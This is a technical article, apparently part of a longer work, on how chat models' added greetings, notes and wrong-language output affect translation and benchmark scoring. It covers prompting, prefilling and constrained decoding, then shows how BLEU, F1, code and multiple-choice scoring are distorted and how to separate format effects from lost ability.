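The simplest remedy is to add a line to the prompt. Briakou and colleagues mention that telling a model to "output the translation and nothing else" works quite well. Qian and Scherrer measured the effect with three prompts. The first contained only the names of the two languages and the source text, the second asked for a translation, and the third also told the model to "only output the target text". The table shows the percentage of outputs that a simple detector flagged for explanations or for text in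 the wrong language.

| Model | Language names only | Request to translate | Request for the translation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3 | 99.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.7 | – | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 55.6 | 28.1 | 9.1 |
| T5Gemma XL | 46.3 | 27.6 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6 | 69.5 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 30B (Instruct) | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

An ordinary request to translate increased the extra text from Llama and reduced it from Qwen2.5, but the explicit instruction helped every model in the table except Qwen3, which had little extra text to begin with. The instruction also cut Gemma's rate of wrong-language output from 31.8% to 0.5%. Gemma could clearly write in the right language, so the language detector had probably misclassified its outputs because of their long English explanations. About one in six T5Gemma outputs still had a problem, mostly that they were in the wrong language.

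For the best models, the true rate of remaining explanations is probably below 3%, because the detector looks for English words such as "explanation", which can also occur in an ordinary translation. With the third prompt, the detected rate was between 2.6% and 3.3% for ten of the 12 models. These models behave very differently under the other prompts, so their rates are probably this close because the detector makes the same mistakes on all of them. Qian and Scherrer nevertheless conclude that prompting alone cannot guarantee a clean translation, and the results for T5Gemma and Qwen2.5 support this conclusion.

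The instruction adds only a few tokens to each request, and a developer can send it through any API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. However, it also suppresses comments that a reader might have wanted, such as a warning that a fragment is ambiguous, and it may not stop a model from refusing.

### Solved examples and fixed openings

Solved examples in the prompt can reduce extra text by showing the model what a bare answer looks like. In *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025), about 66% of translations came with extra text when the prompt had no examples, and 0.18% when it had ten. In the WMT contest, Gemini and Mistral Large still added comments when given three examples, though those were different models and texts.

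APIs accept examples as ordinary prompt text, but the examples lengthen every request, and someone has to write them for each language and task. Badly matched examples can also make answers worse. A single example in another language made Command R answer in the wrong language far more often.

A developer can also write the first words of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. The software places these words in the empty assistant turn, and the model continues from there. If the turn already starts with "The English translation is:", the model is unlikely to add a greeting. Chat models differ most from base models at the start of an answer, which is the part prefilling controls. Prefilling doesn't stop the model from adding a note after the translation, but the software can remove the note by cutting the output at a line break or a closing quotation mark.

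In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* still recommended prefilling to skip preambles and enforce formats. With Anthropic's newest models, a request that includes a prefilled answer returns an error, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, which recommends putting instructions in the system prompt instead. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can still prefill, because they control all the text that the model receives.

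### Answer fields and constrained decoding

A developer who wants to keep the comments can ask for the output in JSON, a data format with named fields, with one field for the translation and another for notes. A program then reads only the translation field. This works only if the model gets the format right. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with JSON and three other formats, and only 55.7% of the outputs were valid when the prompt alone asked for the format.

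Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes. At each step, the software blocks every token that would break the format and rescales the probabilities of the others:

$$p_C(s_t)=\frac{p(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t\in V_t]}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{s\in V_t}p(s)$$

Here $p(s_t)$ is the model's probability for token $s_t$, $V_t$ is the set of tokens that the format allows at that point, and $Z_t$ is their total probability. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. Suppose a model's first token would be "Sure" with probability 0.8 or an opening brace with probability 0.2. JSON output must start with the brace, so $Z_t$ is 0.2 and the probability of the brace becomes 0.2/0.2 = 1, which rules out a greeting. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, this method raised the share of valid outputs to 92.2%.

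The format controls the structure of the output but not the wording inside a free-text field. A model can still write "I'm bored (informal)" in the translation field, so constrained decoding does not replace the plain instruction.

Anthropic introduced the method in its API in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Anthropic's documentation, *Structured outputs*, lists the drawbacks. The first request with a new format takes longer because the API has to compile it, and every request includes some extra tokens that describe the format to the model. The API rejects formats that are too complex and does not support limits on the size of a number or the length of a text. Programs still have to handle outputs that don't fit the format, because a refusal overrides it and an answer that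 reaches the length limit may break off in the middle of the JSON.

Claude Fable 5.2 still supports structured outputs, except for organizations that manage their own encryption keys. It rejects requests that force it to call a particular tool, another common way to get structured answers, since the developer can read the answer from the data the model passes to the tool.

### Do strict formats lower accuracy?

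In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they have to reason in JSON. The software company dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair. Researchers still disagree about whether accuracy drops and, if it does, whether the drop comes from asking for a format or from enforcing it.

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy in formatted answers mainly to the request for a format. They compared models' free-form answers to competition mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. In the six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of 144 comparisons, 72 showed a significant loss and four a significant gain. Formatted answers were shorter than free-form ones in 71% of cases, and correct answers turned into wrong ones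 most often where the length changed most. Formatting may therefore lower accuracy by shortening the reasoning.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three models. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a gain of 5.7 points to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing it then lowered the score by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the models differ so much, an average is a poor guide to any one of them, and a developer has to test the model in question.

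Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement cannot do harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Their proof takes the model's reasoning as given and looks only at the final answer $Y^*$. If the format allows the correct answer, its probability under constrained decoding is

$$P_C(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}\ \ge\ P(Y^*)$$

because each $Z_t$ is at most 1. If a model gives the correct, well-formed answer with probability 0.6, and the format blocks tokens with a total probability of 0.2 at one step along the way, the new probability is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

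The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover the case that worries critics, in which the model has to reason inside the JSON. The constraint then also changes the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves say the effect is uncertain in that case. If the format leaves no room for reasoning, a loss as large as Llama's would not be surprising.

Scoring explains another part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues mark a correct answer wrong if their software cannot extract it, so a method that guarantees the format scores higher. Lee and colleagues tried to credit correct answers in broken formats, which removes most of that advantage. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from constraints that also ruled out impossible answers. For example, a constraint can allow exactly four letters in a task with a four-letter solution, but translation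 has no limit this simple.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated the effect of the format from the effect of a long prompt. Four models attempted 100 hard mathematics problems with three prompts: a short request to think step by step, a long request in prose for specific parts of the solution, and a long request for the same parts in JSON. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Short request | Long request, prose | Long request, JSON |
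|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | – | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost so much largely because it reached the length limit before finishing. GPT-4o mini's 28-point loss remained when Fan quadrupled the limit. Fan concludes that strict formats do harm when a problem already takes up most of a model's capacity. But Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same after the short request, so the only evidence that Haiku had less spare capacity is the loss that the theory is meant to explain. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, JSON lowered the stronger Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 96.2% to 91.0%, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

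Lee and colleagues also tested Haiku 4.5 and found no loss on average. Their formats had only one field for reasoning and one for the answer, while Fan's JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required much more. How much the format required also mattered in Fan's own experiments. GPT-4o mini solved 60% of the problems in free text, 51% when the API required only valid JSON, 34% with the long JSON prompt, and 10% when the API forced it to submit its answer through a tool. In the last case, it wrote no reasoning before answering.

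Enforcing a less common format can sharply reduce performance. GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points when Lee and colleagues enforced XML. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. Its score on the same problems did not fall when they enforced JSON, perhaps because its training had concentrated on JSON.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

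These studies largely agree that the model should reason freely and format only the result. Fan had models solve each problem in prose and then rewrite the solution in JSON, which recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. Lee and colleagues used separate requests for the two steps. Compared with formatting in one pass, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model think before a single formatted answer gave a larger average gain (9.2 points, against 6.8 with two requests) but lowered accuracy in 11 comparisons.

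A more efficient version uses a single output, in which the model reasons in ordinary text and the software applies the format constraint only to the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues report that this adds fewer than 15 tokens. Anthropic's API similarly does not apply the format to the model's thinking, which is always on in Claude Fable 5.2. A separate reasoning field is therefore less useful with such models, and Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal.

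Lee, Nguyen and Fan tested mostly mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, and none tested translation. The nearest evidence is a writing test by Lee and colleagues, in which five models wrote texts in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. A judge model rated these texts 5 to 16 points lower than texts written without a required format, and the loss was about as large when the researchers removed the markup before judging. Having the models think first did not reliably help. A translation in one JSON field needs far less markup than a LaTeX document, so the loss is probably smaller, but a developer would have to compare translations with and without JSON to find out.

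## How extra text distorts automatic scores

The scoring method determines how many points a model loses for adding a greeting or a note. One line of extra text can halve a BLEU score or make a working program count as a failure. Extracting the answer before scoring it avoids much of this loss, but extraction fails more often with some models than with others.

### BLEU

BLEU compares an output with a reference translation by the sequences of one to four tokens that they share:

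$$\mathrm{BLEU}=100\cdot\min\left(1,\;e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-token sequences that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference. The factor with $r$ and $c$ lowers the score of outputs that are too short. Surplus words lower the score by reducing the four shares.

The table shows the scores of three outputs against the reference "The committee will meet again on Tuesday morning .", which has nine tokens including the full stop.

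| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same sentence | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 100 |
| "Sure ! Here is the translation :" followed by the same sentence | 9/16 | 8/15 | 7/14 | 6/13 | 51.3 |
| "On Tuesday morning the committee will meet again ." | 7/9 | 4/8 | 2/7 | 1/6 | 36.9 |

The greeting nearly halves the score of a perfect translation. The reordered sentence is also correct, but it scores even lower.

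Researchers usually add up the counts from all outputs and report one BLEU score for the whole test set. If 100 of 1,000 outputs like these start with the greeting, the shares are 9,000/9,700, 8,000/8,700, 7,000/7,700 and 6,000/6,700, and the score is 91.3. For a single output, the loss is smaller when the text is longer, and a perfect translation of 30 tokens with the same greeting in front would score 80.3.

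The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 3.3 points below the base model on translation from Romance languages into English. If the translations averaged 25 tokens, adding a seven-token greeting to about 29% of them would lower the score by that much. This calculation is only an illustration, because Zhu and colleagues did not report how many outputs had extra text.

### Exact match and F1

The expected answer in a question-answering test is often only a word or two. Suppose it is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris." Exact match gives this zero. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the output's words that are in the expected answer, with recall $R$, the share of the expected words that are in the output:

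$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A model might answer "The capital of France is Paris" when the reference answer is "Paris". Scorers usually remove articles and punctuation first, which leaves five words in the model's answer. Precision is then 1/5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. The wrong answer "The capital of France is not Paris" would score 0.29, almost as much as the correct one.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured how far text matching understates the accuracy of 36 chat models. On four reading tests, including SQuADv2 and DROP, they told the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the exact words from the passage. A program extracted those words and compared them with the expected answer using ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They then compared the ROUGE-L scores with the verdicts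 of a large language model, which agreed with human judges on 97.5% of 3,212 outputs.

The program found a final answer in nearly every output from Gemma 3 27B, but the model's accuracy score was still 28.7 points too low on average. For Microsoft's Phi-4 14B on SQuADv2, the score was 45.5 points too low. This happened mainly because the models followed the required format but wrote more than the expected words after "Final answer:".

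The PPO model that Ouyang and colleagues trained lost 17.8 points on SQuADv2, which is well within the range that wording alone can produce. But F1's partial credit and the solved examples in the prompt probably reduced how much wording lowered their model's score.

### COMET and similar metrics

The effect of extra text on COMET scores is harder to predict, because COMET's developers trained it on human ratings of translations, and those translations probably rarely included a chatty greeting.

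The best evidence comes from MetricX, whose error scores run from 0 to 25. Briakou and colleagues averaged these scores for WMT 2024 with and without the segments on which any model had refused or commented, so the scores on those segments can be estimated. For Spanish, Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 2.84 with them and 1.96 without them. Since less than 13% of the segments were removed, Gemini must have averaged at least 8.7 on the removed segments. GPT-4, which added almost nothing to its translations, averaged only about 2.5 to 3.4 on the same segments.

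Learned metrics therefore don't ignore extra text. But these figures combine refusals, notes and lists of alternatives, so they don't show how much a greeting alone lowers a score. To measure that, an evaluator could add the same greeting to a set of good translations and score them again.

Developers still use COMET on raw translations. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the report on a family of European multilingual models, uses COMET for translation, although it uses language models as judges for most tasks, partly to avoid formatting problems. In its results, Apertus 70B scored 76.0 on the WMT24++ translation test, below the 81.5 of the much smaller Apertus 8B, but it beat the smaller model on the newer WMT25. Extra text or answers in the wrong language could cause such a reversal, though the report does not examine the reason.

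### Program code

A compiler or interpreter normally rejects a file that contains a chatty sentence or a code fence, even if the program inside is correct. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that runs submitted programs against tests. They asked the models for only the code. The table shows the percentage of outputs that passed.

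| Model | Raw output | After removing everything but the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52 | 52 |
| GPT-4, June | 10 | 70 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2 | 48 |

With the extra text removed, the June version of GPT-4 solves nine more programming problems than the March version, though some of that improvement may be luck. The June version's raw outputs score 60 points lower, which makes GPT-4 seem to have lost most of its ability to program. Both June scores come from the same programs, so the difference between them can only be due to the extra text.

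The paper did not originally include the column on the right. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the researchers had checked only whether the raw output ran, not whether the code was correct. They distinguished a model's capability from its behavior, which fine-tuning can change while the capability remains. The later test supports them on this point. The change was still a problem for users, because the June version ignored an explicit instruction, and software that ran GPT-4's code directly would have stopped working.

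Extra text is also a common problem in code translation. *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format* (Macedo, Tian and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 chat models on translating programs between C, C++, Go, Java and Python, with 3,820 translations per model. Between 26.4% and 73.7% of the translations needed cleaning before they could run. When the prompt specified the format and a program extracted the code, extraction succeeded for 92.73% of outputs on average. This raised average accuracy to as much as six times that of the raw outputs.

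### Multiple choice

Comparing the probabilities of the option letters as the first token avoids the need to extract an answer from the generated text. This works well if the model starts its answer with a letter, but if it will most likely start with "Sure", the letters share only the small remaining probability.

According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems, and its 20th most likely about three in ten million. Forcing the chat model to start with a less likely token barely changed how often it solved the problem, but in the base model, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the 20th. The chat model's first token is therefore a poor predictor of whether the answer will be right, at least in mathematics.

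*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the first-token method with the answers that six chat models wrote. The table shows the results on MMLU, in percent, for a prompt that asked for a single letter.

| Model | Questions on which the methods disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
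| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 52.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The first-token method gave every model a lower score. Its answer also differed from the model's written answer on many more questions than the accuracy gap suggests, because accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another.

The first-token method sometimes overstates how well a model answers users. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios section, so its written answers scored zero, but the first-token method still gave it credit. An example in the prompt can also distort the result. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a sample question with the answer "C" before asking for its opinions, the first-token method gave C as the answer about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more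 evenly.

In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the researchers shuffled the options. The exception was a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its written answer, so both methods were about equally stable. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more stable under other changes to the question.

Another scoring method compares the probability of each complete answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested 36 chat models, and their average MMLU accuracy was 39.9% with this method, compared with 62.0% when the models could reason in writing before answering. Reasoning explains little of the gap, because accuracy was still 59.4% when the models were prompted for only the final answer.

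A difference this large can make chat training look more beneficial than it is. *EuroLLM-22B* scores base models by the probability of complete answers and chat models by their written answers. Llama 3.1 8B gets 46.3% on MMLU as a base model and 68.3% as a chat model, an apparent gain of 22 points. *Apertus 1.5* reports a gain of only about 12 points for the same model. *EuroLLM-22B* lists the two sets of scores separately and does not claim that the difference measures the effect of chat training.

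### Mathematics

To score a mathematics answer, software has to find it in the output, convert it into a mathematical expression and compare it with the expected one. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely used ranking of open models run by Hugging Face, had problems with all three steps. It tested models on 1,324 competition problems, with five solved examples in the prompt. Models had to end their answers with the exact wording used in those examples, "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct."

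Many chat models kept their own way of ending an answer. A user reported on the leaderboard's forum that Qwen2.5 72B's chat version had a very different mathematics score from its base model (SandInTheDunes, in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*). The leaderboard's staff replied that this chat model, like those of Llama 3.1, did not follow the format of the examples. At least part of the difference therefore came from the automatic scorer failing to find the chat model's answers, rather than from an effect of chat training on mathematics.

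In February 2025, Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* reported new scores for all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. Math-Verify is a program that converts written mathematics into expressions a computer can compare. The old software missed answers in LaTeX boxes, which DeepSeek models typically use. It also read the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 as 0 and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers.

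With the new parser, models solved 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 points, but the effects were very uneven. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen models and almost tripled for the DeepSeek models, and some models gained nearly 90 points on individual topics. Models that already used the expected format had little to gain.

Hugging Face wrote that Math-Verify had completely fixed the problems it listed, but one of its own examples shows the new parser turning a boxed 41 into 4, though this may be a typo. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues later used Math-Verify on answers after "Final answer:", Gemma 3 27B's score on MATH was 29.0 points too low, and missing answers accounted for only two of those points. The result may depend on how the software passes answers to the parser, but using Math-Verify does not guarantee a correct score.

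### Extracting the answer

The simplest way to extract an answer is with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the text to look for, such as a capital letter after "the answer is". Patterns are fast and nearly free, but they miss answers in unexpected forms, so *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, tries four on MMLU-Pro. It looks for "answer is", then for "Answer:", then for the text of one of the options, and finally takes the last sentence. If all four fail, it picks an option at random. With ten options, a refusal would count as correct about a tenth of the time.

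An output can also contain more than one answer. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 tended to write "No" when asked whether a number was prime, and sometimes then reasoned to the opposite conclusion. Chen and colleagues counted the opening "No", so they marked these outputs wrong even if the conclusion was right. *ABCD* takes the last match for each pattern. This suits models that reason before answering, but it could pick up a later remark about a different option.

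*EuroLLM-22B* compares scoring by pattern matching with scoring by language models. The prompts asked the tested models to answer with "the answer is" and their choice. Three large models were given the question, the output and the expected answer, and each assessed whether the output meant the same as the expected answer. The developers averaged the three verdicts, and a person checked 100 outputs for each model and test. The table shows the accuracy under each method, in percent.

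| Test | Model | Pattern | Judges | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 92.3 | 92 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3 32B | 59 | 90.0 | 90 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 93.0 | 93 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 88.7 | 89 |
| MMLU | Qwen3 32B | 79 | 84.0 | 85 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 80.0 | 80 |

On MMLU, Gemma scores slightly higher than Qwen by the pattern but five points lower by the person's count. Gemma followed the requested format more closely, and bold type or a box around the answer can prevent a pattern from finding it. Across MMLU and two harder tests, the pattern understated accuracy by an average of 10.7 points and never overstated it. The judges were off by an average of 0.6 points, and their two largest errors were both overestimates of two points.

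Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small judge with 210 million parameters on about a million outputs that a large language model had labeled as right or wrong. The table shows their error rates, which are the percentage of outputs on which each method disagreed with the large model's labels. In the mathematics tests, "pattern" means a pattern followed by Math-Verify.

| Test | Pattern | Qwen3 14B as judge | Small trained judge |
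|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 11.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 27.7 | 18.9 | 10.7 |
| DROP (reading with counting) | 23.0 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 26.7 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

The small judge takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop chip and does about as well as a general model almost 70 times its size. But the test favors it, because it learned from the same large model whose labels count as correct. Those labels differ from people's on 2.5% of outputs, so score gaps of a point or less mean little.

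Pattern-matching errors also vary between models, which distorts rankings. Qwen3 32B fell by an average of about 18 places out of 36 on multiple-choice tests, while Gemma 3 4B rose by six. Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama 3 70B left out the required closing words on 92% of MATH problems, compared with 18.5% for the 8B version. The larger model probably used a different ending that it had learned in training.

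Using the judge only when the pattern finds nothing helped much less than using it on every output. The combination lowered the error rate on reading tests only from 27.0% to 24.8%, compared with 10.8% for the judge alone. Most of the pattern's errors occur when it finds text that doesn't match the expected answer.

A second model may need examples or training to identify answers more accurately than a text pattern. Wang and colleagues tested ways to identify the chosen option in answers to opinion questions. Simple text matching was right 55% of the time, while Mistral 7B, given only an instruction, was right 35% of the time. Four solved examples raised Mistral's accuracy to 72%, and fine-tuning on 80 labeled answers raised it to 96%. Qwen3 0.6B was right on half of the MMLU outputs before training as a judge and on 94% afterwards. *xFinder* (2024), a model trained to extract answers, was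 also more accurate than patterns.

Extra text can confuse good judges too. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined 80 cases in which a person and the large model disagreed. Of these, 22% involved long answers with several valid steps or partial answers, and another 33% were ambiguous, for example because the answer went beyond the question. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict did not make them more accurate.

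Asking a model for only its final answer makes the answer easier to extract but leaves no room for reasoning. On GSM8K, the 36 models averaged 43.1% with this instruction and 73.6% when they could reason before stating their answer.

These methods suit tests with a short expected answer. Translation presents a different problem because it has no fixed letter or number to look for, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues leave it to future work. A second model could extract the translation from the surrounding text, but it might also correct mistakes, and the score would then partly measure the second model's skill.

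## How to tell lost ability from changed format

When a chat model scores lower than its base model, an evaluator can retest both to find out how much of the gap comes from format, how much from refusals and how much may be lost ability. The measurement takes six steps:

1. Choose the earlier model to compare with.
2. Give each model the prompt that suits it, then give both the same prompt.
3. Score every output strictly and tolerantly.
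4. Count refusals separately.
5. Compare the two models question by question.
6. Check whether solved examples or brief retraining bring the score back.

Published comparisons usually include only some of these steps.

### The comparison model

The size of a loss depends on which earlier model an evaluator uses as the baseline. On QuAC, a test of conversations about a passage, the PPO version of InstructGPT scored 9.4 points below GPT-3 but 12.8 points below the SFT version, because SFT had raised the score. Changing the baseline can also turn a loss into a gain. After safety training on reasoned refusals, s1.1-32B averaged seven points lower than before, but almost 16 points higher than the chat model its developers had started from.

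Researchers make this choice in different ways. Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax from the model after SFT, so their figures leave out any damage that SFT itself had done. Sun and colleagues start from the reasoning model just before safety training and define the safety tax as

$$T=\max(J_{\text{before}}-J_{\text{after}},\ 0)$$

where $J$ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks. A gain counts as zero tax, which makes it risky to calculate the tax for each benchmark and then average. If chance raises one score by two points and lowers another by two, the average tax is one point even though the average score has not changed.

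In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven finished chat models on legal or medical data. Their baseline is each chat model as its developer released it. That baseline suits a company that adapts someone else's model, but it can't show which abilities the model lost during its original chat training.

The baseline for measuring the total effect of chat training has to be the pretrained model. The baseline for RLHF alone is the model after SFT. The best baseline for safety data is a copy of the model trained the same way without that data, as in the *Tulu 3* experiment.

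### Suitable prompts and a shared prompt

Harmon and colleagues gave their base models solved examples and their chat models an instruction in the chat template. To see how much the prompt mattered, they retested models that had received extra pretraining on code or mathematics, using a chat template and no examples. These models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, largely because they answered in the wrong format. With solved examples, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared.

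But tailoring prompts to each model can introduce other differences. On MMLU, the base models in this study answered without writing out any reasoning, while the chat models reasoned first. Some of the chat models' gains may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training.

A second run with a shared prompt, which gives both models the same examples, instruction and room for reasoning, helps to check whether the chat model has lost an ability or is reacting to the format. If it falls behind only with the shared prompt, the loss depends on how the question is presented. If it falls behind in both runs, the prompt is a less likely cause. Evaluators should choose the prompts on separate practice questions and try the same number for each model, since extra attempts would favor the model that got them.

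Solved examples don't work in tests of truthfulness or safety, because they would demonstrate the behavior the test is meant to measure. Harmon and colleagues therefore left such tests out of their comparisons with base models. They suggest that future studies try examples that show the layout of a question and answer without any real content.

### Splitting the gap

The following example is invented. A base model and its chat version answer the same 1,000 questions.

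| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Right under strict scoring | 800 | 680 |
| Right under tolerant scoring | 810 | 740 |
| Refused | 0 | 30 |

Under strict scoring, the chat model is 12.0 percentage points behind. Let $S$ be a model's strict score and $T$ its tolerant score. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{base}}-S_{\text{chat}}=\big[(T_{\text{chat}}-S_{\text{chat}})-(T_{\text{base}}-S_{\text{base}})\big]+\big[T_{\text{base}}-T_{\text{chat}}\big]$$

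Strict scoring marks 60 of the chat model's right answers wrong and 10 of the base model's, so format accounts for 50 questions, or 5.0 points, of the gap between the models. A gap of 7.0 points remains under tolerant scoring.

The base model solved 24 of the 30 questions that the chat model refused. Refusals therefore account for 2.4 points, and 4.6 points are left:

| Part of the gap | Points |
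|---|---|
| Format | 5.0 |
| Refusals | 2.4 |
| Unexplained | 4.6 |
| Total | 12.0 |

In this test, the last part is an upper limit on lost ability, because some of it may have other causes. The tolerant scorer may still miss some right answers, the prompt may not suit the chat model, or the result may be partly due to chance. Reading a sample of the outputs that changed from right to wrong is the quickest way to find scoring errors.

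*CapTrack* makes a similar separation on a larger scale, with about 14,500 test items from 30 benchmarks. It measures what a model can do with a good prompt, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows a required format. After further training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages. In the Llama models, SFT on the same data reduced the share of outputs a program could read by 9.2%. These are relative changes, so a fall from 50 points to 45 counts as 10%.

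### Valid outputs and right outputs

A model can give a wrong answer in the right format, or an answer that the scorer can't read at all. Toukmaji and Flanigan (2025), in *Prompt, Translate, Fine-Tune, Re-Initialize, or Instruction-Tune?*, proposed a measure called Valid Output Recall (VOR) to separate these failures. It is the share of outputs that use one of the allowed labels, whether or not the label is correct:

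$$\mathrm{VOR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i\in L]$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the model's output for question $i$, $L$ is the set of allowed labels and $N$ is the number of questions. If the labels are 0 and 1, the output "1" is valid even when the right answer is 0, while "The answer is one" is invalid. Strict accuracy equals VOR multiplied by the share of valid outputs that are right.

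Suppose that 890 of the chat model's 1,000 outputs in the invented example are valid. The other 110 are 30 refusals, 60 right answers in the wrong format and 20 wrong answers in the wrong format. VOR is then 89%, and 680 of the 890 valid outputs, or 76.4%, are right. That is higher than both the strict score of 68.0% and the tolerant score of 74.0%. Leaving out invalid outputs can therefore make a model look better than it is, especially if the model tends to refuse hard questions.

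Studies handle invalid outputs in different ways. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) leaves them out, which does little harm because they are only 1.5% of the total, and warns against judging a model by its score alone if it seldom gives a readable answer. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026) reports the share of valid outputs separately, along with an accuracy that counts every invalid output as wrong. In one of its 21 test runs, only 57.7% of the outputs were valid. *Enhancing LLM Evaluations* (2024) found that broken JSON caused many more invalid answers than safety refusals did.

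Toukmaji and Flanigan used VOR to study how to adapt three mostly English base models to Hausa, Luganda, Kinyarwanda, Burmese and Thai. Prompting the original models with solved examples usually worked much better than training them further on text or instructions in the new language. The trained models followed the labels in the examples less often (lower VOR) and predicted text in the new language less well (higher perplexity on the test inputs). Toukmaji and Flanigan concluded that the training had caused catastrophic forgetting of both the language and the ability to learn from examples.

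The lower VOR shows that the models became worse at copying a format, but they may still know the right answers. The perplexity results are also hard to interpret. One of the three training methods replaced the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and perplexity per token is not comparable between tokenizers.

### Comparing item by item

The tolerant scores in the invented example, 810 and 740, don't show how many answers changed. Suppose the individual results are as follows:

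| | Chat model right | Chat model wrong or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 690 | 120 |
| Base model wrong | 50 | 140 |

The chat model fails on 120 questions that the base model solved and solves 50 that the base model missed. Of the 120 failures, 24 are refusals and 96 are wrong answers. The unexplained 4.6 points are the 96 new wrong answers minus the 50 new successes, so up to 9.6% of the questions might involve a lost skill.

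The table also lets us check the assumption behind the split, which was that the chat model would have solved all 24 refused questions that the base model got right. The chat model solved 690 (88%) of the other 786 questions that the base model got right. At that rate, it would have solved about 21 of the 24.

Harmon and colleagues compared models question by question in the same way. The next table gives some of their results for instruction tuning. Each cell shows the percentage of questions forgotten, then the percentage gained, both after their correction for guessing.

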